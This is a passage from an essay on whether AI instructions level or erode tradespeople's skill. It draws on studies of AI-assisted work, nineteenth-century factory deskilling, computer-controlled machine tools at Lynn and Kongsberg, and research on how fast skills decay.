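One explanation for these results is that AI levels skill when it supplies something weaker workers lack, its advice is usually right, and using the advice takes little skill. The taxi app met all three conditions. Slower drivers didn't know where the passengers were, the forecasts were good enough to help, and anyone who could drive could follow the route. The Kenyan owners lacked ideas, which AI could supply, but they also had to recognise the good ones and make them work.

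A simple calculation shows why the conditions have to hold together. To fix a fault, a worker must choose the right repair and then do it properly:

share of faults fixed = share of right choices × share of repairs done properly

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner chooses the right repair 40% of the time and an engineer 90%. The engineer carries out every repair properly. An AI system chooses the right repair 85% of the time, and the beginner always follows it.

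| | Beginner alone | Beginner with AI | Engineer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy handwork (beginner does 95% properly) | 38% | 81% | 90% |
| Hard handwork (beginner does 50% properly) | 20% | 43% | 90% |

In both rows the ratio between engineer and beginner falls by more than half, so by that measure the AI levels skill equally well for easy and hard handwork. But a study that reported only the ratio would leave out that the beginner still fails on most jobs with hard handwork, too many for a sensible firm to send them alone.

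With the same numbers, an engineer who followed every suggestion would drop from 90% to 85%, which may be roughly what happened to the best support agents. If the AI were right only 30% of the time, a beginner who trusted it would do worse than one who guessed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which GPT-4 improved consultants' work on tasks within its abilities but could worsen their work on tasks outside them.

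Most of these studies used older AI. Better models will be right more often, which should help beginners more than experts, as long as beginners can act on the advice. But once everyone gets the right diagnosis, the remaining differences between workers come from handwork and noticing when something has gone wrong, and better advice helps less with those.

### Installation, fault-finding and emergencies

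AI guidance is most likely to level skill in routine installation. Suppose a firm is fitting the same boiler in fifty new flats. A beginner doesn't know the order of the steps or where each part goes, but the glasses can show both, and the firm will have corrected most errors in the instructions after the first few flats. The hand skill still needed depends on the materials, since soldering joints takes more practice than pushing pipes together. Experienced fitters might also save time, as the professionals who assembled conduit did, so the ratio of beginners' time to theirs could fall less than the beginners' progress suggests.

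AI's effect on fault-finding is harder to predict. Beginners lack diagnostic knowledge most of all, so they could gain a lot. The customer support results suggest that the gain would be largest for faults that are new to the beginner but common in the firm's records, such as a frozen condensate pipe. But the support agents' AI could read the whole conversation with the customer. A beginner guided by AI has to gather the evidence by taking pressure readings and noticing what the camera misses, and a badly taken reading can lead to the wrong repair even if the AI interprets it correctly.

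When the evidence is unclear, the system may list several possible causes, which leaves the beginner in much the same position as the Kenyan owners. The easy choice is to press reset or replace the cheapest part. An engineer could find an overlooked cause in the same list and know how to test for it. AI might therefore narrow the gap between beginners and engineers on faults with a clear code and widen it on intermittent ones. A system that gave the beginner one test at a time, and called an engineer when the results conflicted, would reduce that risk.

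In an emergency, the first steps may be simple enough for anyone. An AI system could save a ceiling by telling a beginner where to turn off the water, which an experienced plumber would already know. The repair that follows is less likely to meet the conditions. Serious emergencies are rare, so a system has fewer examples to learn from, and the beginner has little time to question a wrong instruction. A system that gives no advice when it lacks data, as the support assistant did, would not help a beginner who is alone beside a live cable.

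Average performance is also a bad measure of how well workers handle emergencies. A beginner with glasses might match an engineer on 99 jobs out of 100 but mishandle the one with a gas leak. Their averages would be almost equal, so a firm would need to test beginners on emergencies separately before sending them to one.

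## Did nineteenth-century machinery deskill craft workers?

American factories of the late nineteenth century deskilled craft work. Operations that skilled workers had done by hand went mostly to people with little training. Powered machines directly explain only a small part of this, and how factories divided the work probably explains much more. Yet craft workers kept their share of jobs in the American economy as a whole, because the industries that employed them were growing.

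### A hundred pairs of shoes

In 1863 a shoemaker made men's lace-up shoes by hand for $2.50 a day. He traced each customer's feet and carved a pair of lasts, the wooden forms around which he shaped the shoes. He then cut and sewed the leather, nailed on the heels and polished the shoes. At his pace, 100 pairs would have taken about 1,832 hours, or about 18 hours a pair, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time and Labor Costs in Manufacturing 100 Pairs of Shoes, 1923* (1924). By 1895 a factory with 371 workers could make 100 similar pairs in 236 hours of labour, or less than two and a half hours a pair.

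*“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) reports that the shoemaker's work consisted of 72 tasks and the factory's of 173. Steam drove the machines in 80 of the factory's tasks. Workers did many of the others with ordinary knives and scissors. Nobody in the factory traced a foot or carved a last, because the factory bought lasts in standard sizes from a supplier.

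One of the longest jobs was sewing on the welt, a strip of leather that joins the upper part of a shoe to its sole. The shoemaker needed 98 hours to do this for 100 pairs. Ten men using welt-sewing machines did it in a little over six hours of combined labour. The machine operators earned $3.50 a day, more than the shoemaker had, while young women in the same factory earned 10 cents an hour for lacing uppers.

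The labour cost of 100 pairs fell from $458.19 to $59.55. Dividing each figure by the hours worked gives about 25 cents an hour in both years, so the whole saving came from fewer hours of work, not lower average pay. This doesn't show that the factory's workers earned as much as a hand shoemaker would have in 1895, since general wage levels had changed over those 32 years. The factory did pay very different rates for different steps, as Babbage had said a manufacturer should.

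Employers began dividing shoemaking into separate tasks before they had these machines. A textbook from Lumen Learning describes how American merchants paid one group of workers to cut soles in standard sizes, another to cut the uppers and a third to stitch the parts together. The families who did this at home had not trained as shoemakers, so they couldn't ask for a shoemaker's pay.

### The 1899 study of hand and machine labour

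The shoe figures come from a much larger investigation. In 1894 Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to compare production by hand and by machine. His agents covered 672 products, nearly all of them manufactured goods, and published the results in 1899. For every task they recorded what the worker did, the tools and power source used, and how long it took. They also recorded the number of workers and their ages, sex, job titles and pay. Then they matched each task in the hand method to the corresponding task in the factory.

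Wright thought the report too complicated to summarise, and economists hardly used it for a century. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, used a digital version of it to compare 4,398 matched operations used to make 550 products. Most operations are single tasks, such as cutting out a lining, but some combine several tasks that the factory had rearranged.

They measured skill by job title, sorting the report's 1,703 titles into white-collar workers, skilled craft workers, semi-skilled operatives and labourers. They followed a census classification that reserved "skilled" for manual jobs requiring judgement, dexterity, and either long training or an apprenticeship. White-collar workers also counted as skilled, but there were hardly any in these operations.

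| Average share of working time done by skilled workers | By hand | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| All matched operations | 44% | 13% |
| Operations where the factory used powered machinery | 44% | 8% |
| Operations where the factory used no powered machinery | 43% | 18% |

The last row has the most surprising result, that factories gave work to less skilled people even where engines did none of it. For example, a man who cut leather with a knife all day didn't need to know how to make a shoe.

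Atack and colleagues wanted to estimate how much of the change the machines caused, but factory owners had chosen which operations to mechanise. To account for this, they asked an expert in the history of technology to sort the verbs in the task descriptions by whether a machine of the time could feasibly have done such work. "Cutting" and "sewing" went into one group, and "overseeing" and "finishing" into the other. The expert sorted the verbs without consulting the report, so the answers did not depend on any particular owner's decisions.

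With this method, powered machinery raised the chance that an operation lost skill by 10.1 percentage points. Factories used power in 55.3% of operations, and 35.7% of all operations lost skill. Machinery's share of the deskilling was therefore:

(0.101 × 0.553) / 0.357 ≈ 16%

The margin of error is wide, so the machine at the worker's own bench could explain anywhere from about 4% to 27% of the deskilling. Even the top of that range leaves most of the deskilling unexplained.

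Division of labour appears to have mattered more than powered machinery. In the hand method, the average worker did 49% of the operations that went into a product, compared with 9% in the factory. In a second analysis, this difference accounted for about 46% of the deskilling, the larger scale of production for another 17%, and powered machinery for 8%. Atack and colleagues had no equivalent of the verb test to apply to the division of labour, so they don't claim that it caused the deskilling.

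The two causes, machinery and the division of labour, are also hard to separate. Running a machine was usually easier to learn than doing the same task by hand, which made it cheaper to give each worker one narrow job. The 16% includes only the effect of machinery on the operation it performed. If buying a stitching machine led an owner to reorganise the rest of the workshop, the effect of that reorganisation is counted under the division of labour.

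The report probably exaggerates how much skill manufacturing lost overall, because Wright told his agents to find the most advanced factories and the most old-fashioned workshops. For about three-quarters of the products, the agents found no suitable hand workshop nearby and relied on people who had once done the work or employed those who did. Long operations also lost less skill than short ones. When Atack and colleagues gave more weight to operations that took longer, the skilled share still fell sharply, from 37% to 16%.

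Job titles are a rough measure of skill, too. The most common title was "machine hand", which counted as semi-skilled however much the worker knew about the machine.

### Fewer craft workers in factories, but not in the economy

Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, used census records to follow the whole American workforce. They found that in manufacturing, the share of craft workers, who were in the middle of the skill range, fell by more than a third, while the shares of less skilled operatives and labourers and of more skilled managers and clerks rose.

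| Share of workers | 1850 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing: craft workers | 39% | 23% |
| Manufacturing: operatives and labourers | 58% | 65% |
| Manufacturing: white-collar workers | 3% | 12% |
| Whole economy: craft workers | 12% | 12% |
| Whole economy: white-collar workers | 7% | 20% |
| Whole economy: farm labourers | 29% | 14% |

Craft workers' share of all jobs held steady because employment moved between industries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of every 100 workers are in manufacturing and 40% of them have a craft, which makes 6 craft workers. Another 6 work elsewhere, mostly in building. Sixty years later, manufacturing employs 25 of every 100 workers, but only 24% of them have a craft, which is again 6. If there are still 6 craft workers elsewhere, the total is still 12, even though the average factory needs far less craft skill. In the real economy, growing cities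 also needed more builders, many of whom were craft workers.

Wages fit this account. In the 1820s a craft worker earned 1.94 times as much as a labourer, and in the 1870s 1.95 times, after a dip in between. Katz and Margo took these figures from the records of army forts, which hired craft workers such as masons and carpenters at roughly local rates. The figures therefore describe trades that factories had mostly not replaced, and don't show what happened to workers such as shoemakers, who lost customers to factories.

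England may have fared worse than the United States, where the share of craft workers was stable. In *Human Capital Formation from Occupations* (2017), Alexandra de Pleijt and Jacob Weisdorf classified the occupations of more than 30,000 English men between 1550 and 1850. The unskilled share rose from about 20% in the late sixteenth century to nearly 40% in the early nineteenth, mainly because the share of semi-skilled manual workers fell. Highly skilled mechanical workers also became somewhat more common. The change began too early for steam to have caused most of it, and part of it took place in farming, where large farms that hired labourers replaced small ones.

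Machinery later began to raise the demand for skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. Katz and Margo summarise a 1998 paper by Claudia Goldin and Katz that dates this change to the decades around 1900. Goldin and Katz argue that a factory needs skilled people to install and maintain machinery and less skilled people to run it, so its overall demand for skill depends on how many of each a machine requires. Steam-powered factories needed many operatives per machine, as well as labourers to haul coal and materials. Electricity removed much of the hauling, and continuous-process plants, in which material flows through the machinery with little handling, needed few operatives.

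But the skills in demand were increasingly ones that people learned at school. As machines improved, craft workers fell from 25% of manufacturing workers in 1920 to 16% in 2010, while professionals and managers rose from 6% to 32%.

### Weavers at Lowell

Most of this evidence assumes that factory operatives had little skill. Katz and Margo, for example, used the number of women and children a factory employed as one measure of its unskilled labour, though they also say that operatives' skills were far from trivial. The economist James Bessen has shown that the usual classification leaves out some of the operatives' skill.

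His case is the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, where the weavers were mostly literate young women from New England farms who stayed for a limited time. They had served no apprenticeship, yet they took months to become fully productive. A weaver had to keep several looms running, so she had to spot a broken thread and restart the loom quickly.

In 1842 the mills began to give each weaver three looms instead of two. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, found that this would have been unprofitable earlier. Literate workers learned the new technology faster, but local residents, some of whom couldn't read, stayed longer. This mattered because training a weaver took months, and a mill gained little from it if she soon returned to the farm. The mills hired more locals as the advantage of literacy declined.

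*More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen 2008), a study of nineteenth-century cotton weaving, attributes much of the saving in labour to knowledge and skills that weavers acquired rather than to inventions, so the mills had to do more than buy better looms.

Some machines in shoe factories also required skill. Atack and colleagues quote a 1912 description of a worker who trimmed surplus leather by turning a half-made shoe against a fast-moving blade. A slight mistake could ruin the upper. The worker could not make a whole pair of shoes, but an untrained person could not have replaced him immediately.

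This evidence weakens the claim that factory work needed no skill more than it weakens the claim that factories deskilled crafts. Factory work took months to learn, still much less than an apprenticeship of several years, and the new skill covered a narrower range of work. It also usually belonged to different people, so a loom-tender's growing ability did not help someone who had spent twenty years at a handloom.

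### Handloom weavers

Handloom weavers in the British cotton industry at first gained from machinery. The economic historian Robert Allen describes their rise and fall in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2018). In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines made yarn cheap, and weavers' earnings rose because merchants needed many more of them to turn it into cloth. These higher earnings gave inventors a good reason to mechanise weaving as well. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but power looms needed decades of improvement before they could replace handlooms for most kinds of cloth.

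The weavers' pay fell long before their jobs disappeared. Weekly earnings more than halved between the early 1800s and the 1830s. By the usual estimates, Britain still had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820 and more than 40,000 in 1850. Plain weaving was fairly easy to learn, so new people kept entering the trade even as pay declined. Older weavers had few alternatives, since the mills preferred to hire women and young people for the power looms.

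A man who started weaving at 15 in 1805 could therefore have spent nearly all of his working life in a trade that paid less and less. The price of his skill fell, first because of competition from other handloom weavers and then because of the power loom, much as navigation apps reduced the value of a London cab driver's memory of the streets. He still had the skill, and his job had not been deskilled, because working a handloom was as hard as before.

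His children could choose another occupation, and cheap cloth benefited nearly everyone who bought it, but these gains came too late for him or went mostly to other people. A figure for the whole economy, such as the steady share of American workers in craft jobs, can include many careers like his.

### Factory machines and AI instructions

AI instructions at first seem to be the reverse of factory machinery. A power loom did the physical work while a person watched it, whereas with smart glasses, AI would take over the decisions and a person would do the physical work.

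This difference limits what the factory evidence can show about hand skill. A welt-sewing machine made the stitches, so its operator didn't need a shoemaker's sewing skill. A beginner who follows AI instructions still needs hand skill, unless a workshop has already shaped the parts, as in the conduit experiments.

Besides replacing muscle, factories took most decisions away from the people who made the shoes, mainly by reorganising the work. The shoemaker had decided which hide to use, how the shoe should fit and whether it was good enough to sell. In the factory, designers, sorters, foremen and inspectors made these decisions. A third of all factory tasks had no equivalent in the hand method, and about a fifth of those new tasks were supervision, inspection and similar work. An AI system that issues instructions is more like a foreman than a steam engine, because it takes over decisions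 rather than physical work.

Atack and colleagues attribute only a small share of deskilling to powered machines, which makes the history more relevant to AI. Much of the deskilling came with the division of labour, so an employer might deskill a trade with any tool that makes it easier to separate decisions from their execution. AI could be such a tool even though it leaves the physical work to people.

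Division of labour depended on scale, though. The typical factory made about 15 times as much of a product at once as the matching hand workshop. A shoe factory could keep one person busy on a single step because thousands of identical shoes needed it. A heating engineer visits one boiler at a time, and the next may be a different make, so splitting the physical work would gain little.

In some crafts, factories did not take over repair. Atack and colleagues describe how many American blacksmiths turned to mending ploughs and rakes when factories began to make them, while others closed their shops. Most heating engineers and mechanics now also repair factory-made products, which break in different places and in different ways. This variety protected repairers from factories, but it doesn't protect them from AI in the same way, because software can hold instructions for a thousand boilers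 as easily as for one.

AI instructions could reverse the division of labour. Atack and colleagues suggest that AI might make it cheaper to reassign and reorganise tasks. If the law allowed it, a worker with good instructions might fit the boiler, wire its controls and test the flue, a job for which a firm now needs more than one trade. That worker would do more of the steps than anyone does today, but might not decide how to do any of them.

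The measures from the 1899 study would not detect such a change, because they are the number of steps each person does and the job titles those people hold. A worker who carried out the whole repair from spoken instructions would still do every step, as the old shoemaker did, and the job title would show no change if the firm still called that worker a heating engineer. Wright's agents recorded the tool, the time and the pay for every task, but to detect deskilling by AI they would also have needed to record who made each decision.

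## Did computer-controlled machine tools turn machinists into operators?

Computer-controlled machine tools turned machinists into operators in some factories and into programmers in others, sometimes with the same type of machine. The outcome depended on who could write and change the machine's programs. Managers usually decided this, but unions and the practical difficulty of cutting metal limited what they could impose. Like AI instructions, these machines let office staff decide each step of a job, but unlike AI instructions, they also did the cutting.

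### Taylor's planning office and Braverman's theory

A machinist makes metal parts by cutting away surplus metal with a machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who had trained as a machinist, believed that machinists deliberately worked more slowly than they could. The historian David Noble agrees, and explains in *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979) that machinists feared a cut in their pay per piece if they produced too much, and a layoff if the work ran out. They could set their own pace because managers didn't know how long a job took.

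Taylor's solution was to study the work, write down the best method and have a planning office tell each worker what to do. Employers who followed him separated planning, preparation and quality control from direct labour, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Needs and Opportunities for Human Factors Research* (1995). They also divided jobs into narrow, repetitive tasks that people could learn quickly and left workers as little discretion as possible.

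Harry Braverman put Taylor at the centre of *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which started what sociologists call the labour process debate. He argued that managers in capitalist firms separate the planning of work from its execution wherever they can. This lets them pay for less skill, as Babbage had shown, and gives them control, because a manager who depends on a worker's knowledge can't dictate the pace.

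An employer who only wants to save on wages will stop dividing the work once that costs more than it saves, but one who wants control may keep decisions in the office even at a loss.

### From a drawing to a finished part

Suppose a customer wants a steel plate with eight holes, each 10 millimetres wide. A machinist with a conventional machine reads the drawing, decides the order of the cuts, clamps the plate and chooses a drill. The machinist also sets the speed, or how fast the drill turns, and the feed, or how fast it moves into the metal. If the drill's edge can safely travel at 30 metres a minute in this steel, then:

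turns per minute = (30 × 1,000) / (π × 10) ≈ 955

At a feed of 0.2 millimetres per turn, the drill advances 191 millimetres a minute. The machinist works the cranks and levers, listens to the cut, measures the holes and corrects the settings. A planning office can put the formula in a handbook, but a worn drill or a hard patch in the steel requires different settings.

Numerical control means running a machine tool from a stored program instead of having a machinist work it by hand. A programmer turns the drawing into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions, including the speeds and feeds. Early machines read the code from tape. In the 1970s manufacturers began building microprocessors into the machines, and the newer type became known as computer numerical control, or CNC.

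Noble found that operators could rarely just load the metal, press start and stop, and unload the part. In theory, that is all they have to do once the programmer has tested the program, but tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so somebody at the machine had to keep making adjustments. Many manufacturers first put unskilled people on the machines, but soon raised the grade of the job because a crash could wreck expensive equipment.

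Operators also regained some control over the pace. The machines had a dial for adjusting the programmed feed, and Noble often found every dial in a workshop set to 70 or 80%. At 70%, the drill in the example would advance 134 millimetres a minute, so each hole would take 43% longer. Some managers responded by programming the feed at 130% of what they wanted, so a dial set to 70% gave them 91%. Others locked the dials, but then operators couldn't make the corrections needed to produce good parts.

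### Why numerical control beat record-playback

In 1946 and 1947 General Electric (GE), the machine-tool maker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed another way to automate machine tools, called record-playback. A machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back produced identical parts. Each new design still needed a machinist. The system needed no programmers or mathematics, so it would have suited small workshops, but Noble says those workshops never saw it.

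Numerical control began with John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, who persuaded the US Air Force in 1949 to fund it. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated the first machine in 1952. By 1959 the Air Force had spent at least $62 million on the technology. It paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories and promoted a standard programming language that needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers.

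Noble argues that managers also rejected record-playback because it left machinists in control. One person who saw GE's demonstration asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A GE engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that machinists still decided the speeds, number of cuts and output with record-playback, while numerical control gave those decisions to managers. GE had started its automation project in secret, soon after machinists led the biggest strike in the company's history.

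These accounts are good evidence of what some managers wanted, but weaker evidence of why numerical control won. Noble acknowledges that new military aircraft needed complex shapes that record-playback couldn't produce, and that Air Force money attracted manufacturers to numerical control. The reference publisher EBSCO also cites a shortage of skilled machinists, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had warned about in 1947. Noble argues that employers helped create such shortages by shortening or ending apprenticeships. Even so, the Air Force's money and requirements would probably have been enough for numerical control to win in the aircraft industry.

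The wish for control better explains what managers did once they had the machines. Noble asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why operators didn't write the simpler programs. They said operators wouldn't know how to set speeds and feeds. He pointed out that the same people set them on conventional machines. They then said operators couldn't understand the programming language, and he replied that many already read the tapes to see what was coming. One manager finally admitted they didn't want operators to write programs.

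A 1968 British study by Erik Christiansen, which Noble cites, is evidence that the design of the controls mattered. Machinists kept both their old pay scale and control of the whole job only where the firm used record-playback or a simple board on which they could set the program by hand.

### The same machines in Lynn and Kongsberg

In the late 1970s, Noble compared GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway. The two plants had about the same number of employees, made similar aircraft parts and turbines, and used the same types of CNC machine.

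GE did not let operators in Lynn edit programs, and it often locked the controls. If a program failed at night, after the programmers had gone home, the machine would probably stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, all operators learned to program. They changed the order of the cuts, added steps and sometimes restructured a whole program, then saved the new version for a programmer to approve. One programmer told Noble that he didn't mind the changes, because "the operator knows best".

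The Norwegian operators had an unusually strong union. It had hired a government-run computing centre to research the new technology, and it appointed a "data shop steward" to examine every system that managers proposed. Noble says Kongsberg was exceptional even in Norway, so it shows what machinists could do with these machines rather than what usually happened. A comparison of two plants also doesn't establish which arrangement was cheaper.

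Noble also describes an experiment in which a company let workers run part of a plant with no foremen or time clock, and gave them some training in programming. Staff turnover, absence and scrap fell, but the company ended the experiment after a few years. It said extending the scheme would cost too much because the workers in it received a bonus. A union official who had supported the experiment thought the company ended it because it was losing control of its workforce. Either explanation fits what happened, so it is hard to use the case to decide between Braverman's two motives.

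### Who wrote the programs elsewhere

By the late 1980s, office staff and shop-floor workers in American factories often shared control of programmable machines, according to a study of manufacturing plants of various sizes (Kelley, 1989, *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*). This arrangement matched neither Taylor's separation of planning from labour nor the hope that workers would take full control of the machines.

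Kelley then examined which workplaces let machinists write programs. Her *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) uses a 1986–87 national survey of production managers in 21 industries. Technology and the product market did not by themselves determine whether machinists programmed. Small plants owned by small firms tended to give machinists the most opportunity to program, even after she controlled for technical and economic conditions. Machinists might have described the same jobs differently than their managers did.

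B. Kuttner, the owner of a small tool-and-die company in Michigan, had already made a similar point in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in December 1984. He wrote that he had never seen a workshop adopt numerical control successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. The machinist now also planned how to remove the metal, which Kuttner called the opposite of deskilling. He agreed that aerospace firms separated programming from cutting, but claimed that 90% of the machines were in small workshops. The journalist James Fallows replied by citing a 1983 industry survey that found 60% of the machines in plants with more than 100 employees. Kuttner may therefore have been right about small workshops but overstated their share of the industry.

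Companies' choices also differed by country. Chiles (1986) found that German companies made more use of advanced shop-floor skills with numerical control than British ones did. Chiles also surveyed companies in north-east England and found that poor planning could leave the necessary skills with a few key people, which led one company to close. A heating firm that kept all its expertise with one engineer in an office would run the same risk.

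### Skill and jobs across the industry

In *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, Keefe (1991) used wage surveys of American machinery manufacturers to follow 57 machining jobs. Over 30 years, their average skill level fell by about 1% on one measure and did not change significantly on another. It should have fallen sharply if numerical control had turned most machinists into operators, so this is strong evidence against widespread deskilling in that industry. However, skill may still have risen in some workshops and fallen in others.

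Later machines may have required more skill from the people who ran them. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw surveyed 212 American plants that made valves for pipes for *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (2004). Plants that bought new CNC machines between 1997 and 2002 were more likely to report that operators now needed more programming, computing, engineering and problem-solving skills. They were also more likely to introduce technical training, and they moved towards made-to-order valves. At one plant that the researchers studied closely, setting up a job typically took more than eight hours and running it took 46 minutes, so a plant that makes many different valves needs people who can set up machines.

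But most plants already had CNC by 1997, so nearly everyone in this survey was comparing newer machines with older ones. The results therefore don't show whether a CNC operator in 2002 needed more skill than a machinist who had cut valves by hand forty years earlier. Only 5% of the plants required operators to have completed an apprenticeship, while 71% asked for a high-school diploma.

The gain also went to a minority of workers. Plants that bought new machines added about one CNC operator on average but lost 14 other production workers. Bartel and colleagues explain that one new machine often replaced several older ones. A firm can therefore raise the skill of the average job partly by cutting less skilled jobs.

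In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) estimated how computer-controlled (CNC) tools affected employment in seven metalworking industries from the late 1960s to 2007. They measured each industry's exposure to CNC using the tools it had in 1958 and how quickly Japanese, German and Italian exporters computerised each type. Lathes were computerised early, for example, so industries that had relied on them were more exposed. The economists used this measure because firms that are already growing may buy more machines, which would distort a simple comparison of buyers with non-buyers. The table shows what happened in industries with 10 percentage points more exposure, roughly how far aircraft manufacturing was ahead of car manufacturing in 1990.

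| Outcome | Change with 10 points more exposure |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | About 9% higher |
| Production jobs | About 11% lower |
| Jobs for people with no education beyond high school | 14 to 21% lower |
| Jobs for college graduates | About 19% higher |
| Jobs for union members | No clear change |
| Jobs for non-members | About 15% lower |

Some workers in these industries went back to college. Average enrolment among men without a bachelor's degree was about 5%, and it was 2.5 percentage points higher with 10 points more exposure. In areas with many exposed industries, metalworking jobs disappeared but total employment hardly changed, because other manufacturers and shops employed more people. Machinists who moved to another industry may not have been able to use the same skills or earn the same pay.

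The evidence of job losses among production workers is persuasive, since the losses appeared in every check Boustan and colleagues ran. The gain for college graduates is less certain, because it disappears when they leave out the makers of precision mechanisms. Education is also a poor measure of craft skill, because it ranks a machinist with a high-school diploma and twenty years' experience below a new college graduate who has never cut metal.

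The two results are compatible because Keefe measured the skill jobs required, while Boustan and colleagues counted jobs. Employers could have hired fewer machinists while those who kept their jobs used about as much skill as before. Boustan and colleagues also cite Keefe's paper as evidence that workshops replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders. That could have happened in some workshops without changing the industry's average skill level much.

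### The argument over Braverman

Braverman's critics accuse him of comparing modern work with an idealised past. Many nineteenth-century workers were labourers or children in textile mills, and a labourer who moved from hauling castings to tending a machine might have gained skill. His defenders can reply that machinists did have a craft to lose. Brecher (1978), in *Uncovering the Hidden History of the American Workplace*, traces how control over industrial production passed from craft workers to managers. The criticism therefore weakens Braverman's account of the whole workforce more than his account of machinists.

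The sociologist Paul Attewell, who reviewed the controversy in 1987, also discussed workers' resistance and managers' need for cooperation. Under numerical control, the operators who turned their dials down to 70% were resisting, and managers could not just lock the dials because they needed the same people to correct bad programs. In 1971 two industrial engineers recommended bonuses for operators on the new machines, since an uncooperative operator could ruin the return on a very expensive investment.

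Noble shares much of Braverman's view of capitalism but criticises him for assuming that managers got what they intended. A defender of Braverman could answer that resistance only delays managers, who can try again when machines become more reliable, and that they can also pay workers a bonus to cooperate while keeping the programming in the office. GE's locked controls in Lynn support this reply, but the Kongsberg operators count against it, since they programmed some of the most modern machines available.

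Machines also create new skills, such as programming and electronic repair, but an employer may give this work to people other than the machinists. An industry can then employ more engineers and appear more skilled overall while its machinists have less to decide. Kunst (2019), in *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers*, argues that the usual comparison between office and production workers has hidden substantial deskilling among production workers since the 1950s.

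Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by skill. Kenneth Spenner, who reviewed the research in 1983, distinguished the complexity of a job from the worker's control over it, and thought the evidence too weak to support claims of a dramatic overall rise or fall in skill. A CNC operator in Lynn might have watched a complex machine without being allowed to change its program. In 1994, Adler and Borys complained in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work* that research on large samples had still not properly addressed that relationship.

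The evidence from machine tools supports Braverman's account of what many managers wanted, but he was wrong to treat their wishes as a reliable forecast of what machinists would end up doing.

### One tradesperson in a customer's house

Machinists in small firms were the most likely to program the machines, probably because a workshop with eight employees can't keep a full-time programmer busy. A self-employed heating engineer has even less use for a planning office, and has no manager who might want to take decisions away. But even a sole trader could use AI instructions, so people in small businesses would no longer have to do the thinking themselves.

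Variety protected machinists for a similar reason. A firm gains from writing a program only if it makes enough identical parts:

parts needed to break even = hours to write the program / hours saved per part

If a program takes five hours to write and saves six minutes per part, the firm needs to make 50 parts to break even. Kuttner put the smallest practical batch for numerical control at roughly 50, and said that skilled handwork was still profitable below that. A heating engineer effectively works in batches of one. If AI could write good instructions for a particular boiler in six minutes and save the engineer six minutes, it would break even on the first repair.

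AI systems that learn from recordings of experts could affect skilled workers differently from record-playback, which also relied on recording them. A record-playback tape could reproduce only the part that the machinist had made, so the firm needed the machinist again for the next design. Software that has learned from thousands of repairs might guide one that nobody has recorded, so tradespeople who let a firm film their work could be helping it to manage without them.

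Heating engineers would find it hard to copy the union's role at Kongsberg. The union's members worked in one factory and could examine a system before managers installed it, whereas heating engineers mostly work apart and many are self-employed. A sole trader who dislikes the software can refuse to buy it, but an employee may have little say. A boiler maker could also require everyone who services its products to use the same system.

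Mistakes matter at least as much in a house as in a factory. Managers put skilled people on numerically controlled machines because the programs were unreliable and a crash was expensive. A wrong instruction about a gas boiler can injure a family, and the firm is legally responsible for the work, so it has good reason to send someone who can recognise a bad instruction, at least until the instructions become so reliable that the firm thinks it no longer needs such a person.

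A firm would also have to decide what engineers may do when they disagree with the software. It could let them change a repair plan and save the better version for others, as the operators did at Kongsberg. Or it could require the office's permission first, in which case an engineer who has already found the fault on a Saturday night might have to leave the heating off until Monday.

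## Do experienced workers keep their skill when a system does the thinking?

Experienced tradespeople who left diagnosis to AI would probably keep their hand skill but lose some of their ability to find faults. The best evidence for this comes from airline pilots. Studies of doctors have had mixed results on whether using AI made them worse at working without it, and there seems to be no comparable test of tradespeople.

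### How fast people lose a skill

Researchers usually measure skill decay by training people on a task, testing them, leaving them without practice for a while and testing them again. They express the loss in standard deviations so that they can pool results from different tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of one standard deviation moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 16th, measured against the group's scores just after training.

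*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reviews a 1998 study by Arthur and colleagues that pooled 189 results from 53 articles. People lost almost no skill within a day. After more than a year without practice, they had lost 1.40 standard deviations according to Tatel's text, or 1.27 according to his table. Either would be a large loss, but only three results covered such a long gap. The losses also didn't grow steadily, averaging 1.5 standard deviations after one to two weeks but only 0.65 after one to three months. The studies with longer gaps probably used tasks that are easier to retain, since people don't remember more as time passes.

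*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) draws on much more evidence, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It includes only skills that involve physical movement.

| What the test scored | Loss per month without use | Time until people lost half of what they had gained in training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 standard deviations | About 6.5 months |
| Speed | 0.06 standard deviations | About 13 months |
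| A mixture of both | 0.06 standard deviations | About 11 months |

An experienced engineer would probably lose skill more slowly than this, because the studies mostly tested people who had recently learned a task rather than people who had done it for twenty years. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy also fell faster on artificial laboratory tasks than on real-world ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 results on workplace-relevant training, found an average loss of just 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship with time.

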